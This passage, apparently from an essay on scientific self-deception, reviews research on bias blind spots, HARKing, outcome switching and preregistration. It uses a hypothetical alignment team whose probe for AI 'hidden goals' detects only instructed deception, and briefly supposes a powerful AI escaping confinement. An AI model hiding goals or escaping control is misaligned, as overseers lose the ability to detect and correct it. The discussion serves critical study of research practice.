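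Stanford students may have some grounds for thinking they reason better than average, so the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. A smaller gap remained, at 5.05 against 5.85. A gap also appeared among 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, who compared themselves with the other people flying that day.

The students did not rate themselves better than their classmates on everything. They rated themselves slightly worse on procrastination, fear of public speaking and the *planning fallacy*, which is underestimating how long a task will take, though this difference could easily have been chance. Pronin and colleagues think people don't claim to be better on these failings because they find out about them. People know when they are putting off an essay, and they learn that they underestimated a task when they miss the deadline.

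On this account, swapping a problem for an easier one belongs with the biases that people deny, because no missed deadline reveals it. The classifier team's 96% would have looked like good news throughout. Even discovering the swap might not help much the next time, since Pronin and colleagues remark, from experience, that noticing the planning fallacy afterwards does not seem to prevent it from recurring.

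In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how people's tendency to do this could have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

Vanity may partly explain why people overlook their own biases, but *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), by Pronin and Kugler, proposes another reason. People judge whether others are biased by their behavior, but they judge themselves by searching their own thoughts for a biased motive. Since most biases leave no such motive to find, they conclude that they are fair. Trusting introspection in this way is called the *introspection illusion*.

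The theory fits the classifier team well. A member who asks herself whether she dodged the hard problem will look for a moment when she wanted to dodge it. There was none, so she will remember only wanting to catch models with hidden goals. A stranger who doesn't know her intentions has to judge by what the team did, and will see 1,000 statements produced on request and no model with a hidden goal.

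The strength of the theory remains uncertain. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, knew of no earlier replication of Pronin and Kugler's finding. They also suspected that the blind spot comes partly from how researchers ask about it. Researchers typically explain that people show a certain bias, then ask respondents how much the average person shows it. Respondents have just been told that people in general show the bias, but not that they show it themselves, so they feel free to rate themselves as they like.

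In two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, Mandel and colleagues found a strong bias blind spot. Their results supported this explanation of it more than they supported the introspection illusion. Other researchers have replicated the blind spot in preregistered experiments, but it may reflect slightly less self-deception than its name implies.

### Whether ability helps

People who claim to be less biased than others might be right. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) tested this using reasoning errors such as neglecting base rates, as people do when they ignore how rare green cars are. According to a summary by Mandel and colleagues, people rated themselves less prone than others to every error, and those who scored higher on measures of ability and careful thinking had larger blind spots. The measures included self-reported scores on the SAT, an American college admission test,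 and the set of puzzles containing the bat-and-ball problem.

A larger gap would be fair if more able people made fewer errors, but West and colleagues found that performance on the tasks was generally unrelated to ability or to the size of the blind spot. People who thought themselves unusually resistant to a particular error were generally no more resistant to it than others.

Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) did not find the same link with ability. Their participants' blind spots were unrelated to verbal SAT scores and slightly smaller among people with higher mathematics scores. The first study asked mainly about errors of reasoning and the second mainly about social biases. Both relied on self-reported test scores, which seems unwise in research on people's tendency to judge themselves too favorably. It is therefore unclear whether clever people have larger blind spots, but neither study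 suggests that a researcher can rely on her intelligence to reveal her own bias.

### How scientists rate themselves

Besides general ability, scientists have training in bias and a professional duty to avoid it. Zvereva and Kozlov (2021), in *Biases in ecological research*, surveyed ecologists in 40 countries. Of the 779 people who opened the questionnaire, 308 completed it, and the analysis of attitudes covers the 301 of them who had heard of biases. These respondents were almost three times less likely to rate the effect of bias as high for their own studies than for other studies in their field, and seven times more likely to rate it as negligible.

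Senior scientists were about twice as likely as their junior colleagues to call the effect of bias on their own work negligible, and they were also more likely to say they knew the subject very well. Yet early-career scientists could recognise more kinds of bias and were more likely to have learned about them at university. The seniors may have become overconfident or missed the training, or experience may have made their work less biased. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

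Zvereva and Kozlov have some evidence that trying to be unbiased is not enough to prevent bias. In an earlier study, Kozlov and colleagues estimated how much of a site's foliage insects had damaged. When they knew which site the leaves came from and tried to be unbiased, their estimates were much higher than when they did not know.

The largest of these surveys is *Bounded research ethicality* by Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024). Statistics Sweden invited all 33,290 researchers and doctoral students at the country's state-funded universities, and 11,050 replied (33.2%). Respondents read eight rules of good research practice and rated how well they followed them compared with others in their field. About 44% said they followed the rules more than their colleagues, 55% said equally, and fewer than 1% said less. When comparing their field with others, 29% said their own followed the rules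 more, 8% said less, and the rest saw no difference.

Mandel and colleagues' objection has less force here, because the rules describe good practice and do not claim that most researchers break them. It is harder to say how many of the 44% were wrong. On a scale where 4 means "as much as other researchers", the average answer was 0.65 points too high. If everybody had the same average colleague in mind and used the scale in the same way, these answers could all be right only if those who did not reply were worse. The arithmetic is

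0.65 × 33.2 / 66.8 ≈ 0.32,

so the missing two-thirds would have to average 0.32 points below the midpoint, and the people who replied would have to be better than them by nearly a whole point. That is more than the typical spread among the answers, so it is unlikely, though people who bother to answer surveys about research ethics may well be more careful than those who do not.

People may also mean different things by good practice. One researcher may think of her tidy records and another of his openness about failed experiments, and each may be right to feel superior. We can tell from self-ratings like these that some members of a group are probably wrong about themselves, but not which ones. A researcher who learns that her profession overrates itself has a reason to trust her own rating less, but she cannot tell whether she is an exception.

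Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, asked researchers more directly whether they hoped for particular results. Their emails reached 969 researchers who had recently published on how animals think, and 210 (21.6%) completed the survey. 38.8% said they often hoped for one result over another when doing experiments, and a further 39.7% said they sometimes did. Even so, 45.8% said they could often set their biases aside and run an objectively fair test, and 38.4% said they always could.

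They trusted their colleagues less than themselves. 86.0% said that they made claims appropriate to their data when submitting papers, and 7.7% admitted to overclaiming, but 56% thought that other researchers were likely to claim too much. About 20% said that they sometimes used questionable practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, while 52.7% thought that other researchers sometimes did and 27.9% that they often did. They were not rewarded for candour and may have admitted less than they knew, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is sincere. The two sets of answers also do not strictly contradict each other, since a few careless researchers can damage the reputation of a whole field.

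Veldkamp, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016), in *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?*, found that American scientists rated the typical scientist as more objective, rational and honest than other scientists rated the typical highly educated person. Only 10.6% of those invited took part, and they rated scientists in general, not themselves. The result may still matter for an alignment team, because a researcher who doubts her own objectivity might rely on her colleagues' objectivity instead.

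None of these surveys asked researchers whether their studies still addressed the question they had started with. The survey of ecologists came closest, with a ranking of the stages of research by how open they are to bias. The ecologists put interpreting the results first and planning the study second, well ahead of carrying it out. One of the eight Swedish rules is about reviewing and reporting the basic premises of one's studies, which would cover bridging assumptions, but respondents gave a single rating for all eight.

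Of the 68 animal-cognition researchers who added comments about bias, 29 raised, unprompted, the view that it was built into many study designs. One wrote that bias is often strongest in the choice of which behaviours to measure and is well entrenched before anyone analyses the data. Another, commenting on replication, complained that the studies in their subfield rest on flawed assumptions, so they replicate perfectly well and researchers take each success as further proof that the method is valid. Farrar and colleagues counted seven respondents who considered bias and validity a bigger problem than whether results replicate. All of these comments concerned the field or other people's studies.

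## Comparisons of research plans with the published papers

Surveys of bias depend on what researchers are willing and able to report about themselves. If a team has written down its plan, others can compare it with the finished paper without asking the team anything. Researchers have done this in management, medicine and psychology, and found many undisclosed changes in all three fields.

### Hypotheses written after the results

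The psychologist Norbert Kerr named one such change in *HARKing* (1998). The term, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means basing a hypothesis on one's results and presenting it as if one had held it from the start. Suppose researchers predict that a training course will make a company's staff more productive. It does not, but new recruits who took the course stay longer in their jobs. If the researchers write up the study as a test of whether training reduces staff turnover, readers will think the idea passed a test it could have failed.

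Kerr listed twelve harms of HARKing. For example, a chance finding can turn into a theory that is hard to get rid of, readers do not learn which ideas failed, and students get a false picture of how scientists work. He cited survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing were common and that many researchers thought them improper. But he conceded that whether the harms outweigh the benefits was a complex question.

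Some students learned a version of the practice as good writing. In *Writing an Empirical Article*, Daryl Bem tells them they can write the article they planned or "the article that makes the most sense now that you have seen the results". He says the two are rarely the same and the second is the right choice. He recommends building the article around the new findings, even if that means ignoring the original hypotheses. Someone who follows this advice has no reason to feel that she is hiding anything. But her article leaves out the original question, and a year later it may be the only account of the project that anyone, including her, consults.

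The case against HARKing is not settled. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Mark Rubin (2022) argues that Kerr's twelve costs are misconceived, lack evidence, have other causes, or ignore the checks that peer review and open data provide. In an online summary he gives the example of Jane, who sees where her bullet went and then secretly forms the hypothesis that she is a good shot but cannot adjust for wind. Other people can still work out where her bullets should land if that is true, and can ask her to shoot again on windy and calm days, without knowing when she thought of it.

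Rubin's *When Does HARKing Hurt* distinguishes three forms of HARKing. A researcher may build a hypothesis from the results, find one in the literature after seeing the results, or leave out a prediction that failed. A hypothesis from the literature at least was not derived from the new data, although the researcher chose it because it fits them.

Rubin's defence is about whether the data support the final hypothesis. The classifier team's data did support its final claim, but no further testing of that claim would show that it did not answer the original question.

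### Dissertations and the articles made from them

A dissertation usually sets out all the hypotheses that a student tested, so it can serve as a record of what came before the journal article. In *The Chrysalis Effect*, O'Boyle and colleagues traced 142 articles in management and related psychology back to the dissertations they came from, according to Longwood University's *Researchers sometimes manipulate data*.

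Retraction Watch's *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014) reports that the dissertations contained 1,978 hypotheses, of which 889 (44.9%) had statistically significant support. The articles contained 978, of which 645 (65.9%) did. The ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses therefore rose from 889/1,089 ≈ 0.82 to 645/333 ≈ 1.94.

Articles are shorter than dissertations, so authors have to cut something. If they had cut hypotheses without regard to the results, about 45% of the remaining 978, or roughly 440, would have had support. The articles had about 205 more supported hypotheses than that. O'Boyle and colleagues found that authors had dropped unsupported hypotheses and added supported ones. Some had also altered the data or reversed the direction of a prediction, and a word limit cannot explain the reversals.

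O'Boyle and colleagues attribute the changes to the pressure to publish. That is plausible, but the same counts could come from authors following Bem's advice, or from reviewers asking them to remove whatever had not worked. The sample also leaves out dissertations that never became articles, so it cannot show how often students leave an unsuccessful project unchanged.

### Outcomes in medical trials

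Medicine has better records of research plans. Before a trial begins, its organisers are supposed to list the *outcomes* they will measure, such as deaths or blood pressure, in a public registry and mark the most important as primary. Reporting different outcomes without saying so is called *outcome switching*. It gives researchers more chances to find a flattering result, and can also mean that the trial answers a different question from the one planned.

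In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT allows a team to change its outcomes if it reports the change and gives the reason, so the researchers counted declared changes as correct reporting. At least two people checked each trial, and a senior colleague then rechecked it.

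| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 of 5, mostly online only |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 of 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
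| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Trial teams declared only about one in seven of the outcomes they had added. They correctly reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes, a lower share than for primary outcomes. The figures for individual journals are uncertain, since the 25% for the *British Medical Journal* is based on four outcomes, but the overall pattern is not new. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, which found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

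Goldacre's team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 misreported trials. The editors' replies show how differently people can regard a plan. Editors at *Annals* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship" and that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong. They can, but CONSORT already allows authors to change outcomes and asks only that they disclose the change. Editors at *JAMA* regarded errors in a registry entry as mainly a problem for the people who run the registries. Editors at the *New England Journal* cited lack of space, although the journal's trial reports included an average of nearly three unplanned outcomes each. They also pointed out that any interested reader could compare the documents, which took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial.

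Editors at the *New England Journal* made a mistake that resembles swapping one problem for another when they responded to a complaint that an article had left out a planned outcome. The trial, of a hepatitis C treatment, had planned to report whether the virus was still undetectable four weeks after treatment ended. The article gave a figure for the fourth week of the 12-week treatment, and the editors maintained that this was the planned outcome. They seem to have confused the two because both could be called "week 4". The figure from during treatment shows that the drug is suppressing the virus, while the figure from after treatment is a step towards showing that it has cured the patient.

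In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from the 20 trial teams that answered a published letter. Only eight clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy. One team insisted that its methods section made clear that physician-diagnosed pneumonia was not a primary outcome, but the article called it the "co-primary outcome". Three other teams accepted that they had made an error but misidentified it as failing to update the registry to match their paper. Updating it would have removed the discrepancy by erasing the record of their original plan.

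Another team defended itself by explaining that it had fixed its outcomes before anyone saw which patients had received which drug. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of picking flattering results, but it does not show whether the trial still tests what its organisers first set out to test. The classifier team, too, could have changed its question without looking at any data.

### Preregistered studies in psychology

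Psychologists have borrowed the idea of a registry. They can *preregister* a study by depositing a dated plan in a public archive before collecting the data, or at least before seeing them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) examined every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. After they excluded plans they could not locate with confidence and plans that lacked basic details, 27 studies remained to compare with their plans.

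Claesen and colleagues compared 27 studies with their research plans. Two followed the plan on every point checked, and in a third the authors disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the authors did not fully disclose. Most of these changes concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding participants (12 studies).

Many of the deviations were minor. Several authors explained that they had not mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses because everybody does it. Some had deviated because a reviewer suggested it. One team disclosed that it had planned to test 80 children but recruited an 81st by mistake. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations alike, so we can't tell from their count how many would have changed a reader's view of the study.

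Wording gave Claesen and colleagues the most trouble. Authors would write "racial prejudice" in one document and "racial bias" in the other, or "located in the US" in one and "US citizen" in the other. A French student living in Ohio is located in the US but is not a US citizen. When there was reasonable doubt, Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation, which favoured the vaguer plans. The classifier team also moved from the idea of hiding a goal to that of making a deceptive statement through small changes in wording like these.

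Claesen and colleagues sent their assessments to the papers' authors and changed 14 of the 162 in response. One team, whose article covered three studies, pointed out that the assessors had mistaken an undisclosed change in the hypothesis for a change in the analysis. So at least some researchers can see such a change when someone compares their plan with their paper.

van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues made a similar comparison for 300 psychology studies. They found that plans and papers differed mainly on data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. The plans were clearer, and the papers more faithful to them, on how the researchers would measure each variable.

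Ofosu and Posner, cited by Claesen and colleagues, compared 93 research plans from economics and political science with the resulting papers. More than a third of the papers did not stick to the planned hypotheses. In 18% of them, researchers tested hypotheses they had not registered, and four times out of five they did not say so.

### How memory can hide a rewritten plan

An author who has changed her hypothesis could simply remember the old one. Experiments on memory suggest why she may not.

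Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as predictable once one knows how it turned out. In a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Baruch Fischhoff had people read about events that could have ended in several ways, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an outcome, not always the true one. Knowing an outcome made them judge it more likely than other readers did and changed which details of the story they considered relevant, but they were largely unaware of this effect.

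The change in what seemed relevant is the more important result for a research team. Once the classifier team's probe worked, the early conversations about deception would seem like the start of the project, and the ones about goals would seem preliminary. In a study closer to research, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that people who had seen an experiment's results were less surprised by them, and thought them more likely to replicate, than people who had only imagined getting them.

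FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of Fischhoff's original experiment. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. The team behind a failed replication from 2025 concluded that the experiment has low replicability. The successful replication also reproduced Slovic and Fischhoff's result, so the evidence that knowing a study's results changes how people see it is somewhat better than the evidence from the stories.

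In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams tested whether people remember their own earlier beliefs. They asked people how effective spanking is as a way of disciplining children. In a later session, the same people read a one-sided text for or against spanking, gave their current opinion, and tried to recall their original one. Those who read a text that contradicted their view were more likely to change their minds, and people's recollections tended to shift towards their current opinion. How well they had understood the text did not explain the errors in recall.

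The students in Bem and McConnell's experiment made the same error. In both cases the experimenters could detect it only because they had kept the earlier answers.

Researchers have more reminders of their original question than people have of an old opinion about spanking. Emails, old code or colleagues who were present might jog their memory. But the experiments measured a single change of mind, while a project's question can change in a dozen small steps. A researcher who each month remembers last month's question as slightly closer to the current one could end up a long way from the original without ever making a large error.

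### When nobody wrote the question down

Even researchers who register a plan often leave the hypothesis out of it. *The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion of Supported Hypotheses, in Sports Science* identified 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. In 80 of them (59.7%) the preregistration contained no hypothesis, and in another 13 it contained a different one. Readers of those 80 articles would probably assume that the hypothesis was part of the plan, and the researchers might assume so too unless they checked the preregistration.

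It is harder to say how much writing the question down would help. Preregistered studies do report fewer positive results. *Study preregistration* compared studies preregistered with the Koestler Parapsychology Unit in Edinburgh, which investigates claims of psychic abilities, with studies that were not preregistered. The data supported 16 of 100 preregistered hypotheses and 95 of 204 others (46.6%). *Preregistration in practice* cites a larger gap for registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist, with 44% positive results compared with 96% in ordinary papers.

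We would expect these gaps if a public plan makes it harder to replace a failed hypothesis with a successful one. But each gap is between different sets of studies, and researchers who register their plans may also be more careful or test riskier ideas. The gaps also cannot show whether the plan reminded researchers of their question or only made them afraid of getting caught.

Claesen and colleagues' results are a reason not to expect too much from writing a plan down alone. All 27 studies they examined had a public plan that included a research question or hypothesis, yet nearly all departed from their plans without full disclosure. Researchers can use a plan to correct their memories only if they reread it, and a team that is confident it remembers the plan has little reason to take the time.

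A paper can also match its plan perfectly when the question has changed. A medical team might want to know whether a drug prolongs life but register blood pressure as its primary outcome. If it then reported blood pressure, COMPare would count the outcome as correctly reported, even if everyone on the team had forgotten about survival. Van den Akker and colleagues found that researchers followed their plans most closely in how they measured each variable, which is also the part of a plan where a proxy replaces what they want to know.

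The classifier team would also have passed such a comparison, because its question changed in the first weeks, before it had a method to register. If it had preregistered in the fourth week, its plan would have been to train and test a probe on its labelled statements, and it would have followed that plan. Somebody would have needed a note from the first day that mentioned "hidden goals" to catch the swap.

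A mismatch between plan and paper cannot show what an author knew. A reversed prediction could come from a student who hoped nobody would check, or from one who came to believe the new version over two years of revisions. Claesen and colleagues emphasise that they cannot claim anyone deliberately left a deviation unreported. Goldacre and colleagues had more evidence, since the trial teams wrote to defend themselves, but they also declined to decide between honest misunderstanding and deliberate deflection. They raise a third possibility, "motivated misunderstandings", in which researchers do not quite understand the rules on reporting outcomes and are not inclined to learn them, because they only need to get through one round of criticism.

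## Telling sincere self-deception from knowing overclaiming

A "motivated misunderstanding" falls between an honest mistake and a lie, and many unnoticed swaps probably do too. Suppose all four members of the classifier team sign a paper that contains the sentence "We have made progress on detecting hidden goals." The student believes it because her senior colleagues told her so, which is an honest mistake. The postdoc once wondered whether statements made on instruction have anything to do with hidden goals, but quickly found a comforting answer and still believes it. That is self-deception, a false belief that she holds because she wants it to be true. The engineer has never asked himself whether the sentence is true and doesn't much care. The team leader is the only one knowingly overclaiming, because he thinks the sentence is false and signs anyway, since the grant runs out in June.

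The reader sees one sentence and cannot tell which of the four wrote it. There may also be no single answer to whether "the team" was sincere.

### Two accounts of self-deception

To deceive a funder about the probe, the team leader must believe that it does not detect hidden goals and try to convince the funder that it does. Philosophers who give an *intentional* account of self-deception hold that it works the same way, with one person in both roles. This is paradoxical, because the postdoc would have to believe both that the probe fails, as the deceiver, and that it works, as the victim. She would also have to trick herself while knowing about the trick, which should make it fail.

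Donald Davidson's solution was that a mind can hold both beliefs if something keeps them apart. Another solution relies on time, since someone with a bad memory could write a false entry in her diary and be taken in by it years later.

Alfred Mele thinks people can deceive themselves without planning to and without also believing the truth. They do so when their wishes bias how they handle the evidence, and they come to believe something false even though the evidence they have points the other way. One of his examples is an author whose article a journal has rejected. The author hopes that the referees were wrong and decides that they misunderstood a difficult point. A few weeks later he rereads their comments in a calmer mood and sees that they were right. He never held both beliefs at the same time. He only built a case for the conclusion he wanted, as Kunda thinks people commonly do.

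Critics reply that this makes self-deception too much like ordinary wishful thinking. People who deceive themselves often seem to know which evidence to avoid, like someone who is sure she is healthy but never opens the letter from the hospital. Mele can answer that a suspicion is enough to explain the avoidance. If the postdoc suspects that the probe would do badly on a model that is only playing a role, she might keep putting off that test.

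The disagreement matters in practice. If the postdoc fits the intentional account, she knows the truth at some level, and the right question or reward might bring it out. If she fits Mele's, she at most suspects it, and somebody will have to show her the gap.

### Whether believers persuade better

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. A person who believes her own false claim doesn't show the signs that can give a liar away. She also avoids the mental effort of lying, and other people may punish her less if they discover the deception.

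Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, considers the theory powerful but overapplied. He counts an inaccurate belief as self-deception only if the person also has an accurate one, so Mele's rejected author would not qualify. He also thinks self-deception is useful only when an audience might detect a lie. The usual rival explanation of overconfidence, that people think well of themselves because it feels good, does not require an audience.

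In an experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance on a task. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The extra confidence made them more persuasive.

Stated confidence can be a bluff, however. In a summary of this research, Soldà mentions work by Gary Charness and others in which people stated higher confidence when this would deter a competitor from entering a tournament. They may not have believed what they said. She also describes a 2019 experiment by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele that dealt with this problem by asking people in private and paying them for accuracy.

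Its 288 participants took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Before any meeting, everyone privately stated the chance that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made the honest answer the most profitable. Accurate answers should average about 50%, since half of each group is in the top two. The control group averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade employers averaged 62.0%.

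That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it is no longer significant without one control participant who put the chance at 5%. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, so the effect is probably real but small.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers gave the persuaders a hint about their result that was right three times in four. Some people therefore became more or less confident by chance. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate of them by about 0.32 points. This shows that confident people persuade better than doubtful ones, but von Hippel and Trivers's argument requires that believers persuade better than liars. The researchers tried to get at this by teaching some employers to spot lies, but by chance very few persuaders in those sessions received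 a misleading hint, so the results are hard to interpret.

If the theory is right, a team that has to describe its project to funders every year has an ongoing incentive to believe its own description. But the participants had only a few minutes to talk themselves up, and nobody has run an equivalent study on a research group over several years.

### A survey that paid for honest answers

Scientists know things about their own papers that they would rather not admit. A 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried to overcome this reluctance by rewarding honest answers. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. For each of ten questionable practices, respondents said whether they had ever done it, then estimated what percentage of other psychologists had and what percentage of those would admit it.

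One group learned that the researchers would donate to a charity each respondent chose, and that the donation would be larger if they answered truthfully. A control group heard only that there would be a donation. The scoring formula favours answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. People who have done something tend to think it more common than other people do, so under certain assumptions the truth is the answer most likely to score well. Real surveys probably don't meet those assumptions exactly. But respondents did not see the formula, so the main effect of promising a larger donation was presumably to make them believe that lying would cost the charity money.

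Those who admitted a practice also rated whether it had been defensible, from 0 (no) to 2 (yes). These are five of the ten practices:

| Practice | Admitted it, control group | Admitted it, honesty rewarded | Defensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% | 1.84 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.66 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.50 |
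| Claiming that demographic variables made no difference while unsure, or knowing that they did | 3.0% | 4.5% | 1.32 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.16 |

The row on reporting unexpected findings as predicted (HARKing) comes closest to a rewritten question. A reward for honesty gives a researcher no reason to confess if she sincerely believes she predicted her finding. So the rise in admissions from 27% in the control group to 35% with the reward suggests that about 8 people in 100 knew what they had done and would otherwise have denied it. Since 73 in 100 denied it in the control group, that would make about one denial in nine (8/73) insincere. The true share could be higher, because some people presumably denied it despite the reward.

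Everyone else who said no had either never done it or had done it without knowing. The survey cannot separate these two groups, because a self-deceived researcher gives the same answer whether or not honesty is rewarded. The number of self-deceived researchers could therefore be large or tiny.

Researchers who admitted to a practice usually thought it was defensible. The average defensibility rating across all ten practices was 1.70, though this leaves out anyone too ashamed to admit anything. A researcher who learned from Bem to write the article that fits the results can know exactly what she did and see nothing wrong with it. About 35% of respondents had doubted the integrity of their own research at least once.

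Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, object that the survey's figures make the practices look far more common than they are, because the survey counted everyone who had ever used one. If 40% of psychologists had each presented an unexpected finding as predicted in one paper out of 20, it would affect 2% of papers. Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists whether they had ever used each practice and how often, multiplied the two, and got estimates lower by orders of magnitude.

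John and colleagues had seen part of the problem. They asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices, and when the answer options included frequencies, 64% of the admissions were "once or twice". The criticism matters a great deal for deciding how much of the literature to trust. It matters less for whether scientists know when they misdescribe their work, because someone who has done it only once can still know that she did.

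### The dispute over alignment funding

Alignment researchers have raised the same question more bluntly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth claims that most of the field works on easy problems. He thinks this is mainly because people who pick them have results to show, so they keep going and keep their funding, and partly because people flinch from the hard ones. Some commenters argued about whether this amounts to misleading funders.

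One commenter asked whether funders realise that more than 90% of their money (a figure the commenter marked "citation needed!") goes to people who don't seriously claim that their own research would plausibly help to prevent a catastrophe. If funders don't realise this, the commenter wrote, one of the leading explanations should be that these researchers are behaving "materially deceptively, one way or another", which covers self-deception as well as lying. In another reply, someone recalled that five years earlier people said more or less out loud that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat, so they would work on something else and try to get funding because it was vaguely related to AI and safety. This suggests that some of the deception was knowing.

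The commenter on the other side doubted nearly all of this. They said that almost every alignment researcher they knew claimed to be working on the main problem, and that about 90% were doing work that looked good by that standard, including people at the research organisations Redwood, METR and ARC. The commenter argued that these researchers are intelligent and care, so they would want to know if their work obviously could not help, and would work it out. The commenter accepted that academia and the training programmes might be different, and that people sometimes choose problems largely because they are tractable.

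Choosing a tractable problem deceives nobody if the funder knows about it. An applicant who writes "we can't study hidden goals yet, so we will study instructed deception, which may or may not resemble them" has declared the simplification, and a funder can reasonably pay for the work. The two commenters disagree about what researchers claim. Somebody could check this by comparing grant applications with what the applicants tell their friends, but neither commenter offered such a comparison. Their 90% figures are impressions of different groups of people.

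The argument that intelligent, caring people would work it out is good evidence against widespread lying, but it is weaker against self-deception because it assumes the failure is obvious to the person running the project. According to a reply in the same thread, flinching also distorts how people see related questions. For example, someone attached to the idea of confining a powerful AI system might refuse to believe that any system could become capable enough to escape. That refusal would also hide the flaws in a plan to release systems in stages and recall them if they misbehave.

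This could happen, but anyone can use the explanation to dismiss a critic. A researcher who has good reasons to doubt that AI will become so capable looks the same from outside as one who can't bear the thought. Another commenter called such explanations "armchair psychologizing", which is partly fair. Before deciding that a colleague is deceiving herself, one has to show that her claim is wrong, or at least that her evidence points the other way. Wentworth's post assumes this has been shown and links to the arguments elsewhere.

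### Signs that separate the cases

Once there is a real gap between the work and the claim, some observable things help to show whether the author knows about it.

| What to look at | More likely if she believes the claim | More likely if she knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Private notes and messages | They make the same claim as the paper | They admit a gap that the paper leaves out |
| A private bet on the target problem | She accepts odds that match the claim | She declines or asks for much better odds |
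| Her own plans | She relies on the result | She keeps a backup in case it fails |
| Her first reaction to the gap | Puzzlement, or an answer about the substitute problem | A ready answer, or a quick retreat to a weaker claim |
| Her answer when honesty starts to pay | It stays the same | It changes |

Raters could not tell people's explanations of real choices from their explanations of choices they had never made, so we should give little weight to how sure a researcher sounds.

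Dated notes are the best of these sources. A doubt that an author wrote down in March does not show that she still had it when she wrote the paper in November, because she may have settled it by then, perhaps badly. If the team leader wrote "this has nothing to do with hidden goals" the week before submission, he knew that the work did not address them. The postdoc's notes would more likely contain "try on role-play?" and no sign that anybody did.

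A private bet can help show whether an author believes a paper's claim. Suppose the paper implies that the probe would catch a hidden goal 80% of the time, and somebody offers each author a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if the probe catches the next one. The bet is worth 0.8 × 100 − 60 = $20 to an author who believes the paper, but 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −$30 to one who privately puts the chance at 30%. The bet has to be private because a team leader who doubts the claim would accept that expected loss in public to protect his grant. Some people also dislike betting, so a refusal is only weak evidence of disbelief.

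We can sometimes learn more from how the bet is worded than from the answer. If the postdoc sets the terms, she might offer to bet that the probe will get over 90% on a fresh batch of labelled statements. She would be sincere and would probably win, but she would be betting on the substitute problem.

Researchers' reactions to criticism are the hardest evidence to interpret. One commenter on Wentworth's post had explained to many researchers why their current direction was insufficient. They usually accepted the criticism but still believed that their research was valuable, saying that it might be part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. Another participant said that this matched about half of their own experience. Such an answer could be a true belief the researcher had all along, a retreat by someone who knew that the original claim was too strong, or a comforting thought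 that had just occurred to her. If her grant application already describes the work as one part of a larger solution, the answer is not a retreat. The first commenter adds that fitting into a larger solution whose details nobody knows is itself a demanding requirement, and that these researchers had not done the work to meet it.

### Correcting someone who means it

Rewards and penalties can quickly change what the team leader writes, because he already knows what the sentence should say. They do nothing for the postdoc, who already believes what she writes. A rule that authors must disclose the gaps they know about doesn't help either, because she doesn't know about this one. If the experiments on confidence carry over, she will also persuade the team's funders better than he would, and the student will learn the claim from her.

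Accusing a sincerely self-deceived researcher of dishonesty is likely to make things worse. She will search her memory for an intention to mislead, correctly find none, and conclude that the critic is being unfair.

She is in one way easier to persuade than the team leader. She wants to catch models with hidden goals, so if she accepts that the probe does not do this, she has a reason to change the project. The team leader has known for months and carried on. But she can easily answer a general objection with another comforting explanation. A critic would do better to bring her a result she has to explain, such as her probe labelling a model deceptive when it was only playing a part in a story. She might still decide that the label was wrong, correct it, and go back to improving the score.

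## Studies of groups that share one framing

Any member of the classifier team could have asked what its labelled statements had to do with hidden goals. Colleagues often fail to catch what an author misses, even though people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Psychologists have several explanations for this, and the most famous one has weak support.

### Groupthink

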